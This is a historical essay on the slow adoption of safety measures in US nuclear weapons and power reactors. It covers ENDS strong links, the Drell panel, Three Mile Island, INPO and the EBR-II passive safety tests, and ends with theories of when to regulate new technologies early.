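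The crash at Palomares did the most to bring nuclear weapon safety to public attention. In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four bombs collided with its refuelling tanker over the Spanish coast. Searchers found one bomb on the ground and recovered another from the sea in April. The conventional explosive in the other two went off on impact and scattered radioactive material, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Two years later another B-52 crashed and burned near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. The fire destroyed all four weapons aboard, and crews removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water.

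Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion. For that to happen in a weapon of this kind, the conventional explosive around the pit must detonate symmetrically, and an accident will usually set off that explosive in only one place. *One-point safety* means that a detonation starting at any single point will almost certainly produce no significant nuclear yield. The Palomares accident was consistent with this principle but also showed its limits, since detonation of the conventional explosive alone could contaminate a village.

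The quickest response was to cancel airborne alert, the practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air, which the United States did the day after the Thule crash. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee publication of the findings of an independent panel of physicists, reports that no American weapon had released plutonium in an accident since then. Changing the weapons themselves took more than twenty years, and in the meantime many of them remained on alert aboard aircraft parked beside runways.

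### A separate lock against unauthorised use

Unauthorized use was a worry as well as accidents. By 1960 the United States had stationed large numbers of nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied forces would help to deliver them, and members of Congress doubted that American custody was secure. A *permissive action link* is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code.

The idea of locking nuclear weapons with a code came out of safety work. Soldiers place demolition munitions by hand, so a safety device that senses flight would not work on them. For these weapons, the Sandia engineer Don Wilkes had invented a switch that responded to a coded series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory heard about the switch in a routine briefing in 1960, and later that year he travelled with a congressional committee worried about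 custody of the weapons. He saw that the same switch could keep a weapon locked until its holders received a code.

Some of the high-level studies that followed in 1961 concluded that guards and procedures were enough. The armed services insisted on calling the device a "permissive" link instead of a "prescribed" link, its inventors' term. But in June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks installed on all American nuclear weapons assigned to support NATO, with $23 million in extra funding. With his backing, the nuclear weapons bureaucracy was able to carry out the retrofit quickly, and the first kits reached Air Force missile units about seven months after the money became available.

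Sandia has always kept these locks separate from devices that prevent accidents. Stevens explains that both are open switches in the weapon's circuits but need to close at different times. The code lock's switch should close soon after a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. The safety switch should stay open as long as possible, ideally until the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target. If one device did both jobs, a crew that unlocked a weapon during a crisis would also remove its protection against accidents.

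### One in a million

By the late 1960s officials were using several incompatible measures of safety. Some calculated the chance of a nuclear explosion on the assumption that an accident had happened, while others counted the rarity of accidents in the weapon's favour. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to one year or a lifetime. In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Defense Department's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, issued limits that still apply in nearly the same form. They are known as the *Walske criteria*:

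- In normal storage and handling, before anyone sends the signal to prepare the weapon for use, the chance of a premature nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident, before that signal, the chance must not exceed one in a million per accident.
- If the conventional explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. This must follow from the nuclear design itself, without the help of a safety device.

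The accident limit is strict because it takes the crash as given, so a designer cannot meet it by arguing that aircraft seldom crash.

The accident record could not show whether existing weapons met it. Donnell counts 32 American accidents in which a weapon's explosive detonated or burned or in which radioactive material escaped, none of which produced any nuclear yield. If every accident carries the same independent chance *p* of a nuclear explosion, then:

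chance of at least one nuclear explosion in 32 accidents = 1 − (1 − *p*)³²

With *p* at one in a million, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion in the 32 accidents is about 0.003 per cent. With *p* at one in a hundred, ten thousand times worse than the limit, it is about 27.5 per cent, so the United States would still have had a better than 70 per cent chance of avoiding one. By the usual statistical standard, 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion rule out only a chance above roughly 9 per cent per accident. The evidence is even weaker than this because many of the early accidents involved bombs whose cores were separate.

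Military spokesmen cited the absence of accidental nuclear explosions as proof that the weapons were safe, and some told the public that such an explosion was essentially impossible. Sandia's new safety department, which Stevens headed from 1968, concluded that nobody could work out the odds from so few cases, and it began testing the weapons' parts.

### How Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety works

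The tests showed that much of what designers had believed was wrong. They had assumed, for example, that soldered joints would come apart in a fire and that certain short circuits would disable a weapon. Sandia's engineers found that a charred circuit board could carry current along new paths, that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and that an impact could force a switch closed. Parts that were safe in normal use became unpredictable in a crash unless someone had designed them for those conditions.

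Engineers could not foresee every crash, so they looked for a design that would be safe even in those they had not foreseen. By 1972 they had developed Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), which rests on three principles.

*Isolation* means keeping energy away from the parts that could start a nuclear explosion. Designers place those parts in an *exclusion region*, a space enclosed by barriers that block electricity from any outside source, such as lightning or a damaged aircraft's wiring.

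The barrier needs a way in, because a weapon that nothing could reach would be useless. *Incompatibility* means that the way in opens only to something an accident will not produce. The switches at these openings, called *strong links*, are built to survive severe conditions and to stay in the safe position if they fail. One strong link requires a complex pattern, known as the unique signal, that a human operator has to send. The weapon does not store this pattern, and a wrong pattern locks the switch permanently. Another responds to the conditions of the weapon's proper flight. A fall like the one at Goldsboro might imitate those conditions, but it is extremely unlikely to produce the unique signal.

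Because no barrier can survive every fire, designers also rely on *inoperability*, which means that the weapon becomes permanently unable to work before its barriers fail. They make at least one essential part, the *weak link*, from a material that fails under less severe conditions than the barriers and strong links can withstand.

Suppose a bomber burns on a runway with a weapon aboard. At first the barriers are intact and the strong links keep stray electricity out. As the heat rises, the weak link fails and the weapon can no longer produce a nuclear explosion, even if the fire later gets hot enough to breach the barriers and electricity reaches the inside. Engineers rely on basic physical properties such as melting points to be sure that the parts will fail in this order, so they do not need to know how hot the fire will get or how long it will last.

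The one-in-a-million figure comes from multiplying the failure rates of two strong links. The 1990 panel reported that tests and analysis gave confidence that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two links fail independently, both would fail in fewer than one accident in a million. But if the same impact could defeat both links in the same way, the second would add little protection. Weaver notes that independence becomes harder to achieve as a system grows more complicated.

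Nobody can confirm the result by experiment, because testing destroys the hardware and no affordable number of tests would cover every possible accident. Donnell therefore concludes that safety has to be built in because it cannot be "tested in". The panel also thought it physically impossible to prove a risk of one in a million for all contingencies. The figure is best understood as the conclusion of an engineering argument, which is more convincing than the clean accident record but could still contain a mistake.

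### Peurifoy's campaign

Sandia now had a workable safeguard that engineers could design into new weapons. The older weapons, many of them on alert, had been built without it.

In September 1973 Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development. By the end of the year he had reviewed the stockpile in light of the new tests and concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft were a serious risk. He proposed fitting the new system to four older types of bomb, and his superior, Glenn Fowler, agreed.

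Sandia's top managers heard the proposal in February 1974. Some were indifferent and others opposed it outright. According to Stevens, the opponents, chiefly vice presidents Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued that recommending a retrofit would suggest Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research than on the existing stockpile.

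The worry about reputation is hard to defend, though organisations often leave their mistakes uncorrected because of it. The other two arguments had some merit. Refitting a weapon that is about to be retired is a poor use of money, and new designs did eventually spread the safeguard through much of the stockpile. But replacement programmes ran for many years, and the old weapons stayed on alert in the meantime. The 1990 panel found that the government had kept many substandard weapons because it expected new ones.

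After a senior general at the Atomic Energy Commission also failed to act, Fowler put the warning in a letter dated November 15, 1974. He called for the government to retire or refit seven types of weapon over the following decade and replace four more. Until then, he wanted the Secretary of Defense to know the risks, and he wanted these weapons on quick-reaction alert, ready to take off within minutes, only where national security absolutely required it.

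Stevens describes the response as mostly delay, through requests for detailed studies of each weapon. Don Cotter, who had helped to develop the coded locks at Sandia and now held Walske's old post at the Pentagon, saw an exhibit of circuit boards and other parts that engineers had burned and crushed, and reportedly became angry. Sandia kept showing the exhibit, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had attended what became known as the burned-board briefings. An official study of the whole stockpile in 1975 and 1976 produced careful technical work and a common definition of modern safety standards. But in 1985 another presidential task group found that the government had known how to improve the stockpile since 1973 and had begun modifying weapons only in 1984, a delay it called "distressing".

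Even new bombs did not always get the full benefit of the enhanced safety system. The B61-5, the first bomb with this system, entered service in 1977, and some went to F-4 fighters on alert in Europe. These aircraft were designed before the system existed and had no equipment for sending the unique signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send it on the ground, as late as possible. The Air Force instead chose to bypass the switch when loading the bombs, so they stood on alert with one of their two strong links out of action.

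### The missile that forced a decision

The outcome of the campaign finally depended on the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile that bombers carried on alert. Its warhead lacked the enhanced system. Engineers had warned since 1974 that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a parked bomber, could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion.

In February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president of Sandia, invited the council that oversaw nuclear weapons to a briefing, but nobody replied. That July a review for the Department of Energy, led by the consultant Gordon Moe, warned that "attention to safety has waned" and called the potential for an accident unacceptably high. In early 1989 Sandia's president softened the wording of a letter of concern, signed it, and sent it to a less senior official than his staff had suggested, but he got no answer either.

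Senator John Glenn of Ohio visited Sandia in April 1989 and heard Peurifoy speak. Glenn raised the issue with the Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, and Moe then briefed officials at the Energy Department and the Pentagon. The two departments commissioned a joint safety study. In May 1990 the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to leave the missile on alert despite the laboratories' concerns. Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the missile off the bombers in June, while the study was still under way, and made the order permanent in December.

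Stevens took part in the events and was an ally of Peurifoy's, and he acknowledges that others might tell the story differently, so his account of people's motives deserves some caution. His dates are more reliable because the 1985 task group and the 1990 panel, neither run by Sandia, both complained of the same long delay.

Timing probably mattered as much as persistence. The Cold War was ending, so taking a missile off alert was a smaller military sacrifice than it would have been in 1974. Peurifoy and his colleagues had also spent fifteen years preparing the evidence, so they had it ready when a senator happened to visit. It is hard to say whether they could have succeeded sooner, but the coded locks of 1962 suggest that presidential attention would have helped a great deal.

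### The Drell panel

The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of the whole stockpile. In December 1990, thirteen years after the enhanced system entered service, they reported that 52 per cent of American nuclear weapons had it. The rest failed to meet the 1968 criteria. The panel called the system "relatively simple and inexpensive" and found no technical reason for further delay.

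Weaver, by contrast, describes the refit that the stockpile needed in the 1970s as drastic and expensive. Both descriptions may be right, since a modest device becomes expensive when thousands of weapons need it, but neither source gives a total. Building the safeguard in earlier would plausibly have saved money, but this is unproven. The delay did not lead to the disaster that Peurifoy feared, but it meant about sixteen years of extra risk, whose size nobody can calculate reliably.

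The panel blamed much of the delay on how the government made decisions. The policy called for the greatest safety "consistent with operational requirements", and in practice those requirements took priority over safety. The armed service that would use a weapon always chaired the committees that reviewed its safety, and most members reported to that service. Officers on those committees could damage their careers by objecting. The panel wanted independent teams to look for faults in every weapon and take disputes directly to senior officials. It also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a weapon's supporters would have to show that it was safe.

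Some of the panel's concerns were new. More than thirty years after sealed pits were introduced, the laboratories that designed the weapons were still learning how they could fail. Computers had recently become powerful enough to simulate a weapon's explosion in three dimensions, and the simulations showed that the older two-dimensional calculations had sometimes been misleading. Certain warheads carried a greater risk of an unintended nuclear explosion than their designers had believed. The panel praised the government for quickly modifying some nuclear artillery shells in response to one such concern.

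### What the newer weapons still lack

The enhanced system guards against a nuclear explosion but does much less to stop the conventional explosive from going off and spreading plutonium, as happened at Palomares. The panel estimated that such a detonation could contaminate about 100 square kilometres and cost more than half a billion dollars to clean up, while a fire without a detonation would contaminate about one square kilometre.

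*Insensitive high explosive* greatly reduces this danger. According to the panel, ordinary high explosive detonates at an impact speed of about 100 miles an hour, and the insensitive kind at 1,200 or more. But insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a weapon needs more of it and becomes larger and heavier. Insensitive explosive entered the stockpile in 1979, and by 1990 a quarter of the weapons had it.

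In 1983 officials chose ordinary explosive over a safer kind for the new W88 warhead on the Navy's Trident II missile. With the safer explosive, the Navy would have had to carry seven warheads per missile instead of eight, give up perhaps 10 per cent of the missile's range, or accept a somewhat smaller yield. Officials judged the safety benefit minor because submarines and their bases are isolated.

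The panel was less sure, because the warheads sit around the missile's third-stage motor, whose propellant can detonate. In a loading accident, fragments of the motor might strike a warhead in several places at once, which one-point safety does not cover. A safer propellant in that stage would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 per cent. The Navy could also have avoided the loading problem without redesigning anything, by attaching the warheads after the missile was in the submarine. A shutdown at the factory that made the pits had interrupted production, giving the government an opportunity to redesign the warhead. The panel asked for an urgent review of whether to do so.

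The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2013) summarises a December 2012 meeting of weapons scientists, officials and outside experts, and lists the safety features of each warhead type at that time. All seven types had the enhanced nuclear detonation safety system. The W87 land-based missile warhead and all three types carried by aircraft also had insensitive explosive, but the W78, on land-based missiles, and both submarine warheads still used ordinary explosive. Only the W87 and the B83 bomb had fire-resistant pits, which are designed to hold molten plutonium during an aircraft fuel fire.

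One reason for the difference is that the safeguards go in different parts of the weapon. The enhanced electrical system sits outside the *nuclear explosive package*, the part that produces the explosion, but changing the explosive means changing the package itself. The United States no longer carries out nuclear test explosions, which could show whether an altered design still works. Some experts at the workshop trusted computer models and past test data to support such changes, while others preferred to alter as little as possible. Weaver reports that the programme to modernise the B61 bomb dropped its more ambitious safety proposals for similar reasons of cost and development time.

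The people at the workshop were not very worried about accidents with existing warheads. One said that safety "is not something I lose sleep over", and many thought theft and unauthorised use were more pressing. Weaver's reason for continued attention is that much of the relevant experience disappeared after the United States stopped designing new warheads in the early 1990s. Engineers who later refurbished the W76 submarine warhead had to rediscover why their predecessors had made particular choices.

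That refurbishment was also a chance to switch the W76, the most numerous warhead in the American force, to insensitive explosive. The government's weapons agency wanted this change throughout the stockpile, partly because the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads must handle ordinary explosive in a few special rooms, which delays work. The Navy refused, arguing that its warheads face fewer hazards than bombs on aircraft. The Union of Concerned Scientists expected the refurbishment to finish in 2019 and extend the warhead's life by 30 years. On that schedule, the W76 would keep its ordinary explosive until about the middle of the century.

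## Power reactors and the debate over acting early, 1954 to today

In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began a five-year programme to build five different experimental power reactors. One used ordinary water under pressure, as do most reactors running today. Another, the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho, used liquid sodium. In 1986 its operators cut off its cooling at full power, and the reactor shut itself down undamaged. By then utilities had been buying water-cooled reactors for more than twenty years, and regulators had been adding safety equipment to them for almost as long.

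### How a submarine reactor became the standard

A *light water reactor* uses ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel and to slow down the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. The US Navy wanted this type for submarines because it is compact. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, had launched the first nuclear submarine by January 1954. The AEC also assigned his team to build a civilian plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which started up in 1957. A historical comparison of reactor programmes published by NREL, the US renewable-energy laboratory, describes the American commercial reactor as largely an outgrowth of the submarine programme.

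Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) used this history to illustrate an economic theory of lock-in. Some technologies improve as more people use them. Builders learn from each plant, and buyers prefer a reactor type with a track record, so early sales lead to more sales. A type with a head start can then dominate the market even if a rival would have been better with the same experience. The Navy's money gave light-water reactors that head start. Manufacturers extended it in the 1960s by selling plants at fixed prices, and they lost heavily on those sales.

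Cowan notes that many people considered light water inferior to other reactor types, but this is harder to establish. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International agrees that light water was not an obvious choice over reactors cooled by gas or moderated by heavy water, and that nontechnical factors largely decided the outcome. But few faults come to light in a reactor type that is rarely built. Britain stayed with gas cooling and suffered long delays with its second generation of plants, while Canada built a successful fleet of heavy-water reactors. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was also an alternative to the light-water design. The lock-in argument is therefore better at explaining why light water became dominant than at showing that a safer type was passed over.

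Reactors also grew quickly. Shippingport produced about 60 megawatts of electricity. By 1966 American utilities were ordering units of more than 1,000 megawatts, when the largest commercial plants running in the country produced less than 300.

### Emergency cooling and the hearings of 1972–73

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because the fission products are still decaying. This heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first and then falls. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, so just after shutdown it still produces about 200 megawatts, which builds up in the reactor if the cooling has failed. Light water reactors also keep their water under high pressure, so if a large pipe breaks, much of the water turns to steam and rushes out.

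In the small early plants, engineers relied on the containment, the strong building around the reactor, to hold whatever escaped. By about 1967 the AEC's advisers had concluded that the melted core of a large plant might break through it. Safety now depended much more on emergency systems that would pump water back into the core. But in small-scale experiments in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water flowed out through the simulated break instead of reaching the heated core.

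The AEC issued temporary rules in 1971 and held public hearings on them from January 1972 to July 1973. The newly formed Union of Concerned Scientists cross-examined the government's witnesses, and some experts at the AEC's own laboratories turned out to share its doubts. The final rule lowered the temperature limit for the *cladding*, the metal tubes around the fuel, in a calculated accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200°C). About 40 power reactors were already operating in the United States, and many more were under construction.

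The first large test with a working nuclear core took place in Idaho in December 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than the official calculations had predicted. The calculations had erred on the safe side, but nobody could have been sure of that when the plants were ordered. Although engineers had known about the danger for years, they committed to large reactors before they had good evidence that the remedy worked.

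### The changes after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a pump failure at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a loss of water much smaller than those the hearings had concentrated on. A relief valve opened and then stuck open. A control room light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators turned it down because they believed the system contained too much water. About half the core melted, though the containment held and little radioactivity escaped.

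Almost the same sequence had begun at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, in September 1977, but the operators there caught it in time. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors warned colleagues that operators might switch off emergency cooling too early. The company still had not passed on new instructions when the 1979 accident happened. Somebody had noticed the problem and it was easy to correct, so this was not a failure of prediction in Collingridge's sense.

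The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC in 1975, ordered a long list of changes. Plants had to install a direct indicator of the valve's position and better instruments for showing how close the cooling water was to boiling. They had to review their control rooms, train operators for a wider range of accidents, and put an engineering adviser on each shift. Some of these changes were inexpensive, but for plants under construction, a new requirement could mean tearing out finished work and paying interest on the whole project during the delay.

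The cost of these retrofits is difficult to separate from the other causes of rising reactor costs. *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (Komanoff, 1981) found that the real cost per kilowatt more than doubled between American plants completed in 1971 and those completed in 1978. Komanoff thought stricter safety standards explained much of the increase. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) instead attributed more than half of the rise from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising labour. It also found that containment buildings more than doubled in cost from 1976 to 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Late changes to reactors were clearly expensive, but these figures do not show how much of the expense came from making the changes late.

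### Backfits and peer pressure

The industry and the NRC call a required change to an approved plant a *backfit*. After the NRC issued a rush of orders following the accident, plant owners complained that it was imposing changes without checking that they were worth the money. In 1985 the NRC adopted a stricter rule, which requires it to show that a backfit would bring a "substantial increase in the overall protection" of the public and that the increase justifies the cost.

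The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the rule, and in 1987 a federal court struck it down because it might let the NRC weigh costs when setting the basic level of safety required by law. The 1988 version explicitly says that cost does not excuse a plant from changes needed to provide *adequate protection* or to comply with existing rules.

The 2011 reactor meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, tested the rule. Afterward, the NRC's staff proposed filters on the emergency vents of 31 American reactors of a similar type. The staff admitted that the calculated benefits alone did not justify the cost but thought other considerations did, such as the value of an extra barrier. The commissioners ordered stronger vents in 2013 and dropped the filters in 2015. Owners understandably want protection from an endless series of small improvements, but a rule of this kind also makes the original design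 more important, because a safeguard that would have been an ordinary expense at that stage must pass a test to be added later, and it may fail.

In response to Three Mile Island, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Some people now suggest it as a model for AI companies. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, visit each plant roughly every two years, watch people work and give the plant a confidential grade. INPO also circulates reports of mishaps, which the company that built Three Mile Island had failed to do with the Davis-Besse warning.

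INPO cannot shut down a reactor, so it relies on embarrassment and money. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer takes INPO's grades into account. Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that self-regulation worked because every utility knew that another bad accident at any plant could ruin them all. INPO also benefited from the NRC's authority. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after finding operators asleep on duty, and INPO then pressed the owner's board until top executives left.

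American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns at the end of the 1980s than at the beginning. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but training, equipment and regulation were all changing at the same time. INPO's confidentiality may encourage staff to admit mistakes, but it also makes the organization's work harder for outsiders to judge.

### A reactor that could lose its cooling

EBR-II was a small plant, producing 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 of electricity. Argonne National Laboratory conceived it in 1953 and first ran it at power in 1964. According to *Operating and Test Experience with EBR-II, the IFR Prototype* (Sackett, 1997), its designers worried about sodium leaking from pipes, so they put the reactor, its pumps and a heat exchanger in one large tank of sodium, where a leak would not matter. The tank also helped protect against overheating, though that was not their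 main concern, because it held some 340 cubic metres of sodium, which takes a long time to heat up. Sodium does not need high pressure to stay liquid, so a broken pipe would not make it boil away.

The reactor could shut down without its control rods because heat weakens the chain reaction:

1. The pumps stop, so sodium moves more slowly through the core and gets hotter.
2. The fuel and the steel around it expand. More neutrons escape from the core instead of splitting atoms.
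3. Power falls until it roughly matches the remaining flow of coolant.
4. Hot sodium rises and cooler sodium sinks, and this circulation carries away the heat of decay.

The choice of fuel was important here. Hot uranium absorbs more neutrons without splitting, which restrains a sudden increase in power. During a shutdown, however, the fuel cools and absorbs fewer neutrons, which helps the chain reaction recover. The oxide fuel in most reactors conducts heat poorly, so at full power it is much hotter than its coolant. It therefore cools a great deal during a shutdown, and the coolant must become very hot to overcome the effect. EBR-II used a metal alloy that conducts heat well, so its fuel stayed closer to the temperature of the sodium coolant.

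Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987), in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, show how small the required rise in temperature was. Engineers measure reactivity, the tendency of a chain reaction to grow or shrink, in units called dollars. Bringing EBR-II from full power to zero meant cancelling about 0.30 dollars. Each extra degree Celsius in the sodium entering the core removed about 0.0072 dollars, so:

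temperature rise needed = 0.30 ÷ 0.0072 ≈ 42°C

The team worked up to the full demonstration slowly. It had studied the flow of sodium since 1974. In June 1984 the operators stopped the pumps at full power while inserting the control rods (Sumner and Wei, 2012, *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests*). In May 1985 they left the rods out for the first time, at about 17 per cent power. The team compared each result with computer predictions before moving on. Because the last tests would exceed the usual fuel limit of 715°C, the team also heated fuel in furnaces and ran one assembly in the reactor until it failed. The failure was a small breach that released some gas and did no further harm.

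On 3 April 1986, staff at the EBR-II reactor ran two tests from full power. *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II* reports that about 60 visitors watched, including 13 foreign specialists.

For the first test, the operators bypassed the systems that would normally insert the control rods after a loss of flow, then switched off the main pumps. Chang, Mohr and colleagues (1987), in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II*, report that the core's temperature rose substantially, peaked after about 90 seconds, and then fell much lower as the chain reaction died away. Planchon and colleagues had calculated that the hottest cladding might reach 802°C, after allowing for uncertainties. Nobody measured the temperature there, but sodium temperatures in an instrumented part of the core agreed well with the central prediction. For a similar test in which the pumps took 300 seconds to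 stop instead of about 95, the calculated maximum was 672°C.

In the second test they stopped the flow of sodium that carried heat from the tank to the steam system, and kept the emergency coolers from opening automatically. The sodium entering the core warmed from its usual temperature of about 371°C, and the power fell towards zero as the rise approached 45°C, close to the simple estimate. The sodium leaving the core cooled from its usual temperature of about 473°C. Neither test damaged the fuel or the plant.

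The results depended on specific conditions. The pumps slowed gradually because engineers had changed their controls to use the energy of a spinning generator, and a small auxiliary pump ran on a battery. The analysis showed that EBR-II would have needed its control rods if both main pumps had stopped abruptly at high power. For the first test, the team had a special high-temperature shutdown ready to insert the rods if something went wrong. They had also cut power to the motors that move the rods, because a rod withdrawing by mistake could have overpowered the natural feedback.

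So EBR-II was inherently safe against certain cooling failures, which is a major advantage, but the tests did not cover accidents that begin with a surge of power. They also did not examine sodium's main disadvantage, which is that it burns in air and reacts violently with water. EBR-II's steam generators had double-walled tubes for this reason and never leaked, but other sodium reactors have had leaks and fires. Planchon and colleagues calculated that large reactors with metal fuel would respond to cooling failures in much the same way as EBR-II. Sackett expected large savings from simpler safety equipment, though one small, government-funded prototype could not prove that.

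### What Chernobyl did and did not change

Chernobyl exploded 23 days after the tests, but engineers had been pursuing inherently safe reactors for decades. EBR-II's main features date from the 1950s. In 1956 a group that included the physicists Edward Teller and Freeman Dyson set out to design a research reactor that would be safe even if its operators behaved foolishly. The result was TRIGA, whose fuel limits its own power, and it was running by 1958. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), the first attempt to show that natural feedback could protect a sodium-cooled core was made at the French reactor Rapsodie in 1983. The Argonne abstract *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II* reports successful low-power tests in May 1985.

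Chernobyl was also a different kind of accident from those tested at EBR-II, although Idaho National Laboratory has written that the tests simulated the failures that caused the meltdowns at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. The comparison with Three Mile Island is fair but loose. At Chernobyl, the power ran out of control within seconds, partly because the chain reaction in that design grew stronger when its cooling water turned to steam. EBR-II behaved in nearly the opposite way. Soviet engineers knew about important weaknesses in the Chernobyl design before 1986 but made their main corrections, including different fuel and a faster shutdown system, after the explosion. Russia was still running several modified reactors of this type in the mid-2020s.

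The accident may have made people more willing to listen. Kotek (2016), in *30th Anniversary of the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II Heat Removal Tests*, a tribute for the US Department of Energy, says news of Chernobyl overshadowed the Idaho tests, but many of EBR-II's features have since come to be seen as requirements for advanced designs. Official interest was already growing. Between 1986 and 1988, analysts working for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission checked the designs of two proposed sodium-cooled reactors, PRISM and SAFR, that would shut themselves down and use moving air for cooling. Their results were mostly very close to the designers'.

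Utilities did not buy either one. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. The EBR-II case suggests a narrower version of this claim, because engineers did develop a safer reactor but had no market for it. American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, so there were no new plants that could use the idea. Congress ended the EBR-II programme in 1994, and the reactor closed that September.

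Most reactors now in operation are still light water reactors, and roughly two-thirds of the world's fleet has been running for more than thirty years. Inherent and passive safety has spread mainly through new models. The AP1000, a light water reactor from the American company Westinghouse, began operating in China in 2018 and can cool its core for three days without pumps or operators. In 2023 Chinese engineers cut power to the cooling systems of the HTR-PM, a gas-cooled plant, and showed that it cooled naturally. In 2024 the American company TerraPower began site work in Wyoming for a sodium-cooled plant with metal fuel, about seventy years after EBR-II was conceived.

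### Three answers to the timing problem

Nuclear power was one of Collingridge's main examples of an inflexible technology. Because he thought forecasts would often fail, he looked for ways to make mistakes less damaging. Genus and Stirling describe several of his remedies, which people who cite him for the dilemma often overlook.

Collingridge advised choosing options with a low *control cost*, meaning the cost of correcting a wrong decision. He also favored technologies that are insensitive to error. People can find and correct a mistake in such a technology quickly, and the loss makes "little difference to the final pay-off". He wanted society to keep several options open and to build many small units instead of a few huge ones, even if that meant losing some economies of scale. If the costs of a mistake were unknown, he preferred the option with lower fixed costs.

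He thought electricity planners did the reverse because of what he called the *hedging circle*. They feared a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast generous growth in demand and built large plants to meet it. Consumers then got used to plentiful electricity, which seemed to confirm the forecast. To planners who reasoned this way, a big reactor programme looked like the cautious choice.

A large light water reactor does badly by these standards. It takes years to build and decades to pay for, and a rare fault may stay hidden for much of that time. But almost any ambitious new technology starts out this way, which is the weakness of Collingridge's approach. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* warns that taking his criteria seriously could mean no new technologies at all. He also wanted the people affected to have a say, even a veto, but he did not explain how to decide who they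 are.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distrusted early control more deeply. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted *anticipation*, predicting and preventing dangers, with *resilience*, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and learn from them. He argued that a society that forbids every trial that might go wrong loses the knowledge those trials would have produced, along with the wealth that helps people survive bad surprises. Guarding against thousands of possible dangers would also exhaust its resources, even though most of those dangers never occur.

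Wildavsky still thought anticipation made sense where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. He also doubted that more safety devices always make a nuclear plant safer, because each one adds complexity and gives operators something else to misunderstand. Three Mile Island gives this some support, since a misleading indicator and an overloaded control room contributed to the accident. But trial and error works only when people can survive and reverse the errors. The people harmed by an error may also not be the ones who wanted the trial, and they have less reason to value what society learns from it.

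Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse took a middle position in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986). They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect, and asked why these risks had led to so much less disaster than people feared. They found elements of a common strategy, in which regulators or scientists took strong precautions while they knew little. They then tested the most important uncertainties, watched what happened, and tightened or relaxed the precautions accordingly.

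Genetic engineering is their clearest case. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued strict rules for laboratories. Experiments and experience suggested that most of the work was safer than scientists had feared, so the institutes began relaxing the rules within a few years, which kept the burden of early caution low.

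Nuclear power followed the strategy only partly. Early American regulators insisted on containments and preferred remote sites, and the containment at Three Mile Island worked. But utilities scaled up faster than anyone could learn from the plants already running. Morone and Woodhouse relied on cases in which catastrophe had not happened, or not yet, and a good record can come from luck as well as good strategy. One of their cases, climate change, looks much less like a success now than it did in 1986.

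Their approach seems the most useful of the three for serious, poorly understood dangers. Wildavsky's works better for frequent, small, reversible harms, and Collingridge's helps most while there is still a real choice between designs.

### How often are early warnings wrong?

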